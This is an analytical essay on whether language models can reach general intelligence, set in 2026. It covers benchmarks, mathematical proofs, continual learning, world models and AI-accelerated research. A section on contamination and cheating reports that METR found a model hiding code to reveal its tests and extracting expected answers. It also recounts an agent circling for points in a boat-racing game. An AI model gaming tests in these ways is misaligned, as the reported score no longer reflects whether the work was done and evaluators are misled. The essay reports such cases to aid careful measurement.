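| None | 35.2% for about $49,800 | 96.7% for about $23,500 |

With OpenAI's memory features, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Without them, Astra scored 36 points lower even at maximum reasoning effort and cost about $9,000 more. So a good part of what looks like intelligence on this test is a model's ability to retain what it has already worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should do well with the standard software.

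Testing people costs far less. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Astra's notes are perhaps the best sign that it was learning the rules rather than trying moves at random. It invented a shorthand for each game to record details such as the player's position, direction and inventory. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to fight guards and predict patrols as it discovered them.

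The scoring has changed since the test came out, which complicates comparison with March's scores. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline was the second-best human on each level, so one unlucky early choice could ruin a score. The newer baseline is easier to meet, but that can hardly explain most of a rise from below 1% to 62.7%, let alone to 99.9%.

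ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Counting actions measures only how much experience Astra needed inside each game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for any practice on similar games during training.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about novelty

Mathematicians can rule out one kind of preparation almost completely. If nobody has solved a problem, no training text contains the solution.

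On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to a Live Science report that month, *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can also happen without an outside force. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, appeared the same month.

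Famous successes make a biased sample, because people rarely announce failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on LessWrong in December, avoids much of this bias by starting from the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. It found that 32 of them had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, or two per six months. Mentions are only a rough guide to a problem's difficulty or importance, but the increase is too large for that to matter much.

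The results of 2026 refute the older claim that LLMs only recombine their training data, if it is taken strictly to mean that a model can't produce a correct result that its training text doesn't contain. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, whatever process produced it.

A looser version of the claim is that LLMs put known ideas together in new ways. That may well be true of many of these proofs, but it is also true of most human proofs. Anyone who argues that this limits LLMs now has to say which discoveries can't be made by combining known ideas, and can no longer answer "famous open problems".

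In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a Japanese edition of their MIT Technology Review essay, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in September that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The Navier–Stokes proof gives this some support. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, people supplied more of the central idea than OpenAI's account suggests. But the strict claim would hold only if something similar were true of many of the 32 problems. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the more general worry that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine might reach by trying a huge number of cases.

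The mathematical results are much weaker evidence of generality. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to as much as 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. Effort on that scale works when a checker can easily reject every wrong proof. A company can't try a merger ten thousand times and keep the attempt that worked. People also posed the problems, so the results don't show whether a model can find a question worth asking.

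### Contamination and cheating

*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers are in the training data, so a model can recall what it should have worked out. It is a serious problem for old public tests, but it can't explain solutions to open problems, and testers can guard against it elsewhere. For example, METR keeps some tasks private, and when it uses outside companies to run models with downloadable weights, it requires them not to retain the data.

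Keeping a test's tasks secret doesn't help if developers train a model on similar ones. They could build thousands of small games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the hidden ones. The model would then have a real skill, but a narrower one than its score suggests. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of this has happened. This is one reason to give the Remote Labor Index more weight than its modest percentages might suggest. Developers can also train a model on imitation freelance projects, but they would have to cover many trades, and a model that learned them all would be more general.

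Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

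METR normally has people review suspicious runs and rescore them, so its published time horizons shouldn't contain much undetected cheating of the kinds it knows about. A model that can find holes in a test is very capable in one sense, but exploiting them doesn't show that it can do the task, and wouldn't give a customer the working software they asked for.

### Tasks that a program can check

A program can score all of METR's original tasks, competition mathematics and most coding tests. Developers train models on the same kinds of task, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs automatic checking. The tests therefore measure models where training has helped them most. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gain.

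METR has some direct evidence of the difference. In follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Its November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models did improve on the design task, from "clearly below" the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with Claude Opus 5.5, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend to them.

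The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against this objection. No program can decide whether a commissioned design is as good as a professional's, so people judge it, and the best agent's success rate still rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. Some skill clearly carries over from work a program can check to work that needs a human judge. But the index has little bearing on decisions such as which research project to start or whether to trust a supplier. A freelance brief states what the client wants, and a judge can compare two finished files side by side, while these decisions come with no such brief or comparison.

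### Uneven ability

Doing well on one mental task is much weaker evidence of general ability in an LLM than in a person. People who do well on one such task tend to do well on others, which is why an employer can learn something from a short test. Anyone who could solve research problems in mathematics could surely learn to fill in a customer database. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary use of a computer.

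Percentages from two different tests aren't strictly comparable. More broadly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so it is hard to tell whether a rise in score was a large or small improvement. An uneven profile partly reflects how hard the testers happened to make each test. But the tasks in OSWorld are ones office workers do every day, while very few people could do the mathematics, so the order of difficulty for the models is plainly different from the order for humans.

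METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If that pattern holds generally, models are behind in their weak areas but improving at a similar rate. At the present rate, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter would trail by 6.6 doublings, or two years, and a field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter would trail by three years. Premise 3 would then hold after a delay, which is roughly what people who expect AGI from LLMs tend to believe.

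Much depends on whether the weak areas are improving at the same rate. METR chose fields that had usable tests, and progress may be fastest in those fields. A model that stores no lasting memories has a horizon of zero on tasks that require them, so repeated doubling would leave it unchanged.

### Tests and ordinary work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who treat results on software tasks as a forecast for knowledge work in general. METR mostly agrees. It explains that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and assume no knowledge of the project. Its task times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor.

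Several organisations have now measured the gap between how models do on tests and how they do on the organisation's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks its staff do. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models that score highest on its own index of capabilities. Epoch AI is only one small research organisation, and its work probably requires more judgment than most. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set.

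Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the difference. At 80% reliability, the models' horizon on employees' real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. An employee who knows the code may need 16 minutes for a change that would take METR's contractors an hour or more. Naam derived the longer figures from Epoch AI's index rather than from direct measurements by METR, and he discusses the objection that the index is a poor basis for them. Another objection is that employees sometimes ask for the impossible. If one request in five were impossible, a perfect model could only just reach 80% success. These points could plausibly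 explain a gap of several times, but they seem unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap.

Naam's other finding would weaken premise 3 more if it held up. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts, so the gap widened. A widening gap would mean that much of the rise on tests doesn't carry over to ordinary work at all, whereas a constant gap would mean only that ordinary work comes later than the chart suggests. Four months of data from a single company can't establish this, particularly if employees gave the models harder jobs as the models improved, as most people do with a capable assistant.

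## What critics say language models cannot learn

LLMs' inability to learn on the job may explain part of the gap between their test scores and their performance at ordinary work. An employee who has spent six months on a project knows which parts of the code tend to break and whom to ask about them. An LLM starts every job with the weights it had at release. Critics think lasting learning is one of several abilities that language-model training can't produce. If they are right about even one ability that general intelligence needs, premise 4 is false.

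Critics disagree about what language models are missing. Yann LeCun wants models that learn how the world behaves by observing it. Richard Sutton and David Silver want agents that learn from their own trial and error, and Gary Marcus wants explicit rules and symbols. These arguments are more about how to build general intelligence than about whether it can be built. In a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

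### Why a released model stops learning

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is *catastrophic forgetting*. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, explain that an update that helps with a new task can disturb the internal representations that earlier tasks depend on. Ideally, training would keep the total loss low across all tasks so far, but the data for earlier tasks is often no longer available.

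A toy network with a single weight, w, might have a loss of (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Training on the new task alone moves w to 3, where the loss on the old task is 4. Training on both moves w to 2, where each loss is 1. A real network has billions of weights, so some setting of them probably works very well for both tasks, but training on the new data alone won't necessarily reach it.

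Researchers often measure forgetting by *backward transfer*:

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning the task)

If a model scores 80% on tax questions just after learning them and 60% after later training in biology, its backward transfer on tax is −20 points.

Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which continual fine-tuning damaged domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. Some of the loss may be superficial, though, because another study they cite found that models sometimes kept the knowledge and only stopped applying it to the task.

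The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) tested it on a model with 2 billion weights, trained in stages to manage computing systems. Without replay, the model finished one of two task sequences no better than a program that copied the answer to the most similar training example. Replay nearly eliminated the forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe a similar result for pretraining, in which models of up to 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no forgetting.

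Replay requires the old data, which a hospital or a bank may not be allowed to keep. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the source of forgetting when that data is unavailable. They froze different parts of the network and found that the forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. Output embeddings are the numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the embeddings after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be applied during training.

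Sutton goes further and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with him and his former student Khurram Javed. The results with small models make that plausible, but nobody has yet shown a leading model that keeps changing its weights for months while it works for customers, without losing older skills. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a method that aims toward this by updating a model's weights using feedback on what the model did after deployment, and by rehearsing earlier experiences from the same work.

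A company would have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed even if the problem of forgetting were solved. Safety tests apply to the weights the model had at the time, so the company would have to keep retesting a model that it constantly updated. Millions of customers also share one set of weights, and *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running LLM systems safely, points out that people can sometimes extract memorized text from a model. If the model learned from a law firm's documents, their text could appear in answers to a competitor.

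### Notes in place of new weights

In most deployed systems, developers change what the model reads rather than its weights. They give it a longer context, retrieve documents for it, or let it write notes for its next session. *RADE* argues that people use "continual learning" for demands on quite different timescales, and that changing weights is the wrong way to meet some of them. For instance, remembering that a client prefers short emails should take one line in a file.

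When a long job filled the context of OpenAI's coding agent, the software summarized the history, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-6 Astra notes that carry over from one context to the next, and let it search earlier messages and test results for anything missing from the notes.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods updated the model's weights, while others updated only its prompt or notes. No method handled every kind of change well.

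In one experiment, a model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. A method that rewrote the prompt raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as a teacher while the model learns something new, left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

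Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The researchers tested whether the model could learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without damaging its knowledge of facts that had stayed the same. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, because the previous version kept pulling it back towards old answers. Reinforcement learning did better on this test, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise. Rewriting the prompt taught the model the most new facts, but did some damage to the old ones.

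Because Qwen3-8B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, the study supports the claim that different changes call for different kinds of learning better than it supports the claim that notes can't work. But agents can get worse at tasks they used to solve even when their weights stay fixed. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* found that this can happen when developers simply add tools, skills or helper agents, with backward transfer of −34.7% in the worst case. An agent with more options can presumably choose the wrong one.

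The most direct test of learning from practice gave a different result within months. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes, and only the final fifth of the games counted. The best models available in July showed no improvement. An experienced person scored 20 out of 21, far above any of these models.

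The models made poor use of their practice games. Players build a deck before each game, and Epoch AI counted 32 basic types of deck, but every model used a single type for at least half of its practice games. Even an expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

In October Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games, the first models to do so. Some LLMs could therefore learn from practice by the end of the year, so July's result does not prove that LLMs can't.

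ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* also points to fast progress. It gives agents very long tasks with feedback along the way, and finds that their learning speed within a task has doubled about every three months across model generations. The average results follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time almost perfectly, but averages over many tasks tend to be smooth, so the fit is weak evidence about any one task.

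It is unclear how much of what people learn over a long career a language model could keep in notes. A file can record a client's preferences or why a repair failed. It may not be able to hold what a surgeon or an editor learns from twenty years of practice, because they couldn't put much of it into words. A model also has to find and read the right note every time, whereas it can use a skill in its weights without looking anything up.

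### How much experience people and machines need

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words at three quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Person, by age 20 | About 220 million words | |
| Chinchilla | About 1 trillion words | About 4,800 times as much |
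| Learner driver in Florida | 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 mph | |
| Waymo's driving system | More than 200 million miles | About 130,000 times as much |

The driving figures, apart from the assumed speed, come from Transformer. Waymo's system isn't an LLM, and it has driven billions more miles in simulation. Its record shows that the need for large amounts of data is common to today's neural networks, not just models that learn from text.

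These ratios overstate the human advantage. A learner driver has already spent sixteen years watching things move, with a brain that evolved to do so. The same person would probably not learn to predict protein folding from 50 hours of practice. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better at "the things that are relevant in the human world".

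A developer also has to pretrain a model only once. Afterwards the model may need very little new experience, as when Astra finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the typical person. Every copy of the model shares what it learned in training, while each human driver has to learn from scratch. Training on a trillion words may be acceptable under the economic definition of AGI, but it counts heavily against LLMs under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns.

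Language models' need for large amounts of data matters most where data is scarce. LeCun makes a similar point about post-training. Developers pay experts to write good answers, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so training always misses a "long tail" of them. A model that seemed brilliant can then fail at something basic because it wasn't trained on that version of the question. Reinforcement learning has reduced the need for experts' answers mainly in mathematics and code.

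### LeCun's case for world models

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of reality, which lets people try out actions in their heads first. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces today's interest in world models to this idea. LeCun's definition is similar. Given the state of the world and an action someone is considering, a world model predicts the next state:

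next state = F(current state, action)

An agent with a good F can plan, even in a new situation. It considers several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun thinks a pure LLM can't do this, because it produces one token after another without searching for an output that achieves the goal.

He also thinks that predicting raw data is the wrong way to learn F. Prediction works for text because a model has a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability. Video has no such list, and even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A model can instead make a single prediction, but if a ball might roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error shows a faint ball in both places.

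LeCun's *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary of what comes next. Let x be what the model has seen, y what follows, and a an action. The two approaches reduce different errors:

predicting pixels: ‖ y − G(x, a) ‖²

JEPA: ‖ f(y) − P(f(x), a) ‖²

Here f is an encoder, a network that turns an image or video into a list of numbers, and P predicts the list for y from the list for x. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which lets us calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

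The danger is that the encoder leaves out everything. If the encoder f gives the same output for every input, P can predict it with zero error, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, training has to push the encoder to keep as much information as it can while still making prediction possible.

Meta built a version of JEPA called V-JEPA 2 while LeCun was there. Transformer reports that a robot using it could move unfamiliar objects on command. The result is real but modest compared with what LLMs do with text. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that gave theoretical support for JEPA's training target but showed that current models remain brittle.

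In July, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun still considers LLMs a dead end. Yet his objection about planning applies mainly to the claim that scaling alone is enough. He accepts that a system can reason if an LLM generates many candidates and a second network chooses among them, and says only that such a system is no longer a pure LLM. An LLM with tools can also build a small world model, as Astra did when it wrote code to predict the guards' patrols in ARC-AGI-3.

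Some of his evidence is also out of date. In the conversation with Manyika, he says the models that work well for proteins are specialized. By November, general models were designing proteins that bound their targets, though with help from specialized models. His evidence about physical work holds up better. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says LLMs still make many mistakes with maps and physical scenes, according to 蒋. She isn't a strong supporter of the alternative either, complaining that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks and that nobody knows what such a model must contain.

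### A board inside one model and a broken map inside another

Training a model to predict tokens might lead it to learn a world model, even if that isn't an explicit goal of the training. A model can use abstract representations to predict a word, and two experiments have looked for them.

In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or told it the rules. When they examined its internal activity, they found a representation of the board that the model used to choose its moves, according to Transformer.

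In the other experiment, researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, yet the map implied by their internal representations contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. These flaws became apparent when the researchers required detours; 蒋 reports that a model that had given sensible routes from A to B then did very badly.

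The difference probably comes from which errors raise the model's loss in each task. In Othello a single move can flip pieces across the board, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. A model that doesn't track the board will soon suggest an illegal move, and its loss will rise. Most taxi journeys follow familiar streets, so a model can do well by learning which turns usually follow which. A mistake about a street that few journeys use adds almost nothing to its loss.

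If that is right, training a model to predict sequences can produce an accurate world model but doesn't guarantee one. Good performance on ordinary cases can't show whether a model has one, so testers have to try disruptions such as a blocked road. This gives LeCun's side a reason to distrust fluent answers about the physical world, but it doesn't support the claim that token prediction can never produce an accurate world model. Both experiments used models trained on one narrow kind of data, whereas a leading LLM has been trained on street maps, guidebooks and geometry, and can write a route-finding program when a task requires one.

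### Agents that start without human data

Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual". He sees a model that learns in one phase and works in another as a historical oddity. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant correction. Sutton estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence.

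His former student David Silver led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning. In 2017 Silver's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence. He is betting that a system can reach general intelligence the same way, by learning from experience and play instead of human text.

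Silver wants AI systems to gain their knowledge through trial and error. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning, but mostly to strengthen what a model has already learned from human text, and the model stops learning once it is released.

Learning from rewards is very hard for an untrained model when success is rare. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model picks each token at random from a list of 50,000. Its chance of success is about 1 in 10⁴⁷, so it would effectively never receive a reward to learn from. Chess avoids this problem because even two unskilled players will usually finish a game, and many of those games have a winner. As the player improves, self-play keeps supplying an opponent of similar strength.

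AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, because the rules of chess fully determine what each move does. Managing a hospital has no such rules, and an agent can't learn to do it by making millions of mistakes in real hospitals. Sutton's own argument that the world is too complex for any simulator makes this problem harder for Silver, unless agents can learn from far less experience than they need now. Designing the reward is also difficult. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race. Marblestone thinks models that start from human text are probably safer, because they learn roughly normal human values along with the language.

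Sutton and Silver's strongest point is that human data can't contain what people haven't discovered. The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken this point as an objection to LLMs, but LLMs found those proofs partly through the trial and error that Sutton and Silver favor. Their approach may therefore matter more as a larger part of LLM training than as a replacement for it.

### Rules and symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack explicit variables and rules. In one of his early examples, a network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it still ended its answer with 0, because the part of the network responsible for the last digit had never had to produce a 1. A program with the rule "output whatever x is" would copy any number, because x is a variable that can stand for any of them. Marcus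 concludes that reliable intelligence needs a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic systems, usually called *neurosymbolic AI*.

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to co-found Unreasonable Labs, has a related worry about invention. He told Transformer that LLMs are like a very dense net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven. His company combines LLMs with a symbolic system that can revise its own concepts after deployment. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked for a printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the combined system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. Scientists had published on such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show that the combined system can invent what an LLM can't.

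*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers better evidence for symbols. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network. It attempts the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by searching for a short program that explains the examples, and got 13.33% right on the public set at the remarkably low cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Both scores are low for 2026. Case and Danger present the work as a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

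Most leading LLMs already work with symbolic systems. An agent that writes and runs a program gets exact variables and rules from the programming language, and the proof checkers used in the year's mathematical results are entirely symbolic. Someone who agrees with Marcus can say that this is the hybrid he asked for. A defender of LLMs can reply that the model learned to use these tools through ordinary training, without anyone building human concepts into the network. Both can be right, because Marcus objects to neural networks working alone, and few people now plan to reach AGI that way.

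### What the alternatives have raised and shown

Investors have put large sums into these ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Four of the six new cofounders came from DeepMind, and three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its chips, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

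ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that world-model companies disclose little about their work. In September a vice president of LeCun's company, AMI Labs, said it was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products. World Labs, founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has shown more of its work. Its Marble system creates environments that people can explore. The newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* reports that the company has released another system, Atlas, to developers.

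| Company | Best-known figure | Approach | Money raised in 2026 | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict abstract states | $1.03 billion | No product |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate scenes | $1 billion | Marble's demonstrations; Atlas |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | No product |
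| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | LLMs with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | An early design demonstration |

The three largest sums add up to about what Anthropic spent on computing in one month of the third quarter. The companies are also very young, and neural networks went decades with few results, so the companies' lack of results is weak evidence against their ideas.

World Labs has written that systems that generate worlds, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city can look flawless from above but fail when someone tries to drive through it. This is close to LeCun's objection to predicting pixels, and it shows that world-model companies are betting on different approaches. Oliver Cameron, who runs a third such company, Odyssey, compared current systems to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. To improve as LLMs did, they will need much more data, ideally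 first-person video of everyday tasks. Startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. If this works, world models will have improved through much the same scaling that their supporters consider inadequate for LLMs.

### Hassabis's one or two ideas

Demis Hassabis stands between the critics and the people who expect scaling to be enough. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. This is a judgment with no calculation behind it, but the large companies are spending as if they shared it. Google DeepMind works on models that simulate the world. Its Genie 3 can generate an interactive scene from a written description, though an agent can stay in the scene for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study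 new architectures.

Of the supposed gaps, continual learning is the most likely to require a new idea. Models have only just begun to improve with practice, and they do it without lasting changes to their weights. Reliably modeling the physical world is the next most likely, at least for definitions of AGI that include physical work. Arguments that LLMs need symbolic systems have mostly become arguments for tools that LLMs already use. Data efficiency is a serious gap only where data is scarce or the definition of AGI requires it.

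A missing idea could also add to LLMs rather than replace them. The transformer was one big idea, and developers added reinforcement learning to it without starting again. If the next idea is a way to update weights safely every night, the result will still be an LLM with additions, and premise 4 will hold in its broader sense. If the next idea is something like JEPA or Silver's agents, premise 4 will fail, and the argument will depend on premise 5, that research done with and by today's models can find what they lack.

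## Whether AI systems can do the remaining research

Premise 5, that research done with and by LLMs will supply whatever they lack, doesn't require AI systems to work alone. It would also hold if people kept choosing the problems and the models did most of the research.

### How a coding product becomes a research tool

Coding agents are commercial products, but they can also speed up research on LLMs, which consists largely of code. An agent can now write much of the code that prepares the data, trains a small test model and compares the results. Faster experiments lead to better training methods, which produce better models and therefore better agents for the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* only for the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The company says it has not reached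 this point.

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), whose colleagues at METR partly disagree with him, estimated how much research output would increase if researchers produced eight times as much code. If coding is half of a researcher's job, a standard formula from economics multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Every model he tried gave more than 2, but only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Agents tend to write longer programs, and people ask them for code they would not have written themselves. If the amount of useful code only quadrupled,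 the same formula gives 2.

Anthropic has since measured automation by task, using about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude analyzed how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude may be biased when grading its own maker's use of Claude, but a constant bias is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

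This loop makes it harder to separate foundational from use-inspired research. An engineer who makes a coding agent better at finding bugs is serving customers, and Stokes would have put that work in Edison's quadrant. But the same improvement also helps a colleague who is testing a new network design, so much of the ordinary product engineering at AI companies now helps foundational research. Stokes might still have kept this engineering out of Pasteur's quadrant, because making a tool faster does not by itself produce understanding.

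The loop also gives some support to the view that research should start from uses, but mainly when the use is coding, because better coding agents speed up research on LLMs and a better system for medical notes mostly doesn't.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's securities filing that "closing the loop" is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At OpenAI, researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October. This growth shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but not how much the agents speed up research.

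### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at the company, starting on August 12, and did roughly as much work as two and a half people would full-time. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute.

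METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| METR's calculation | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
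|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, some of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Like most tests in this field, the index is also limited because it covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of them.

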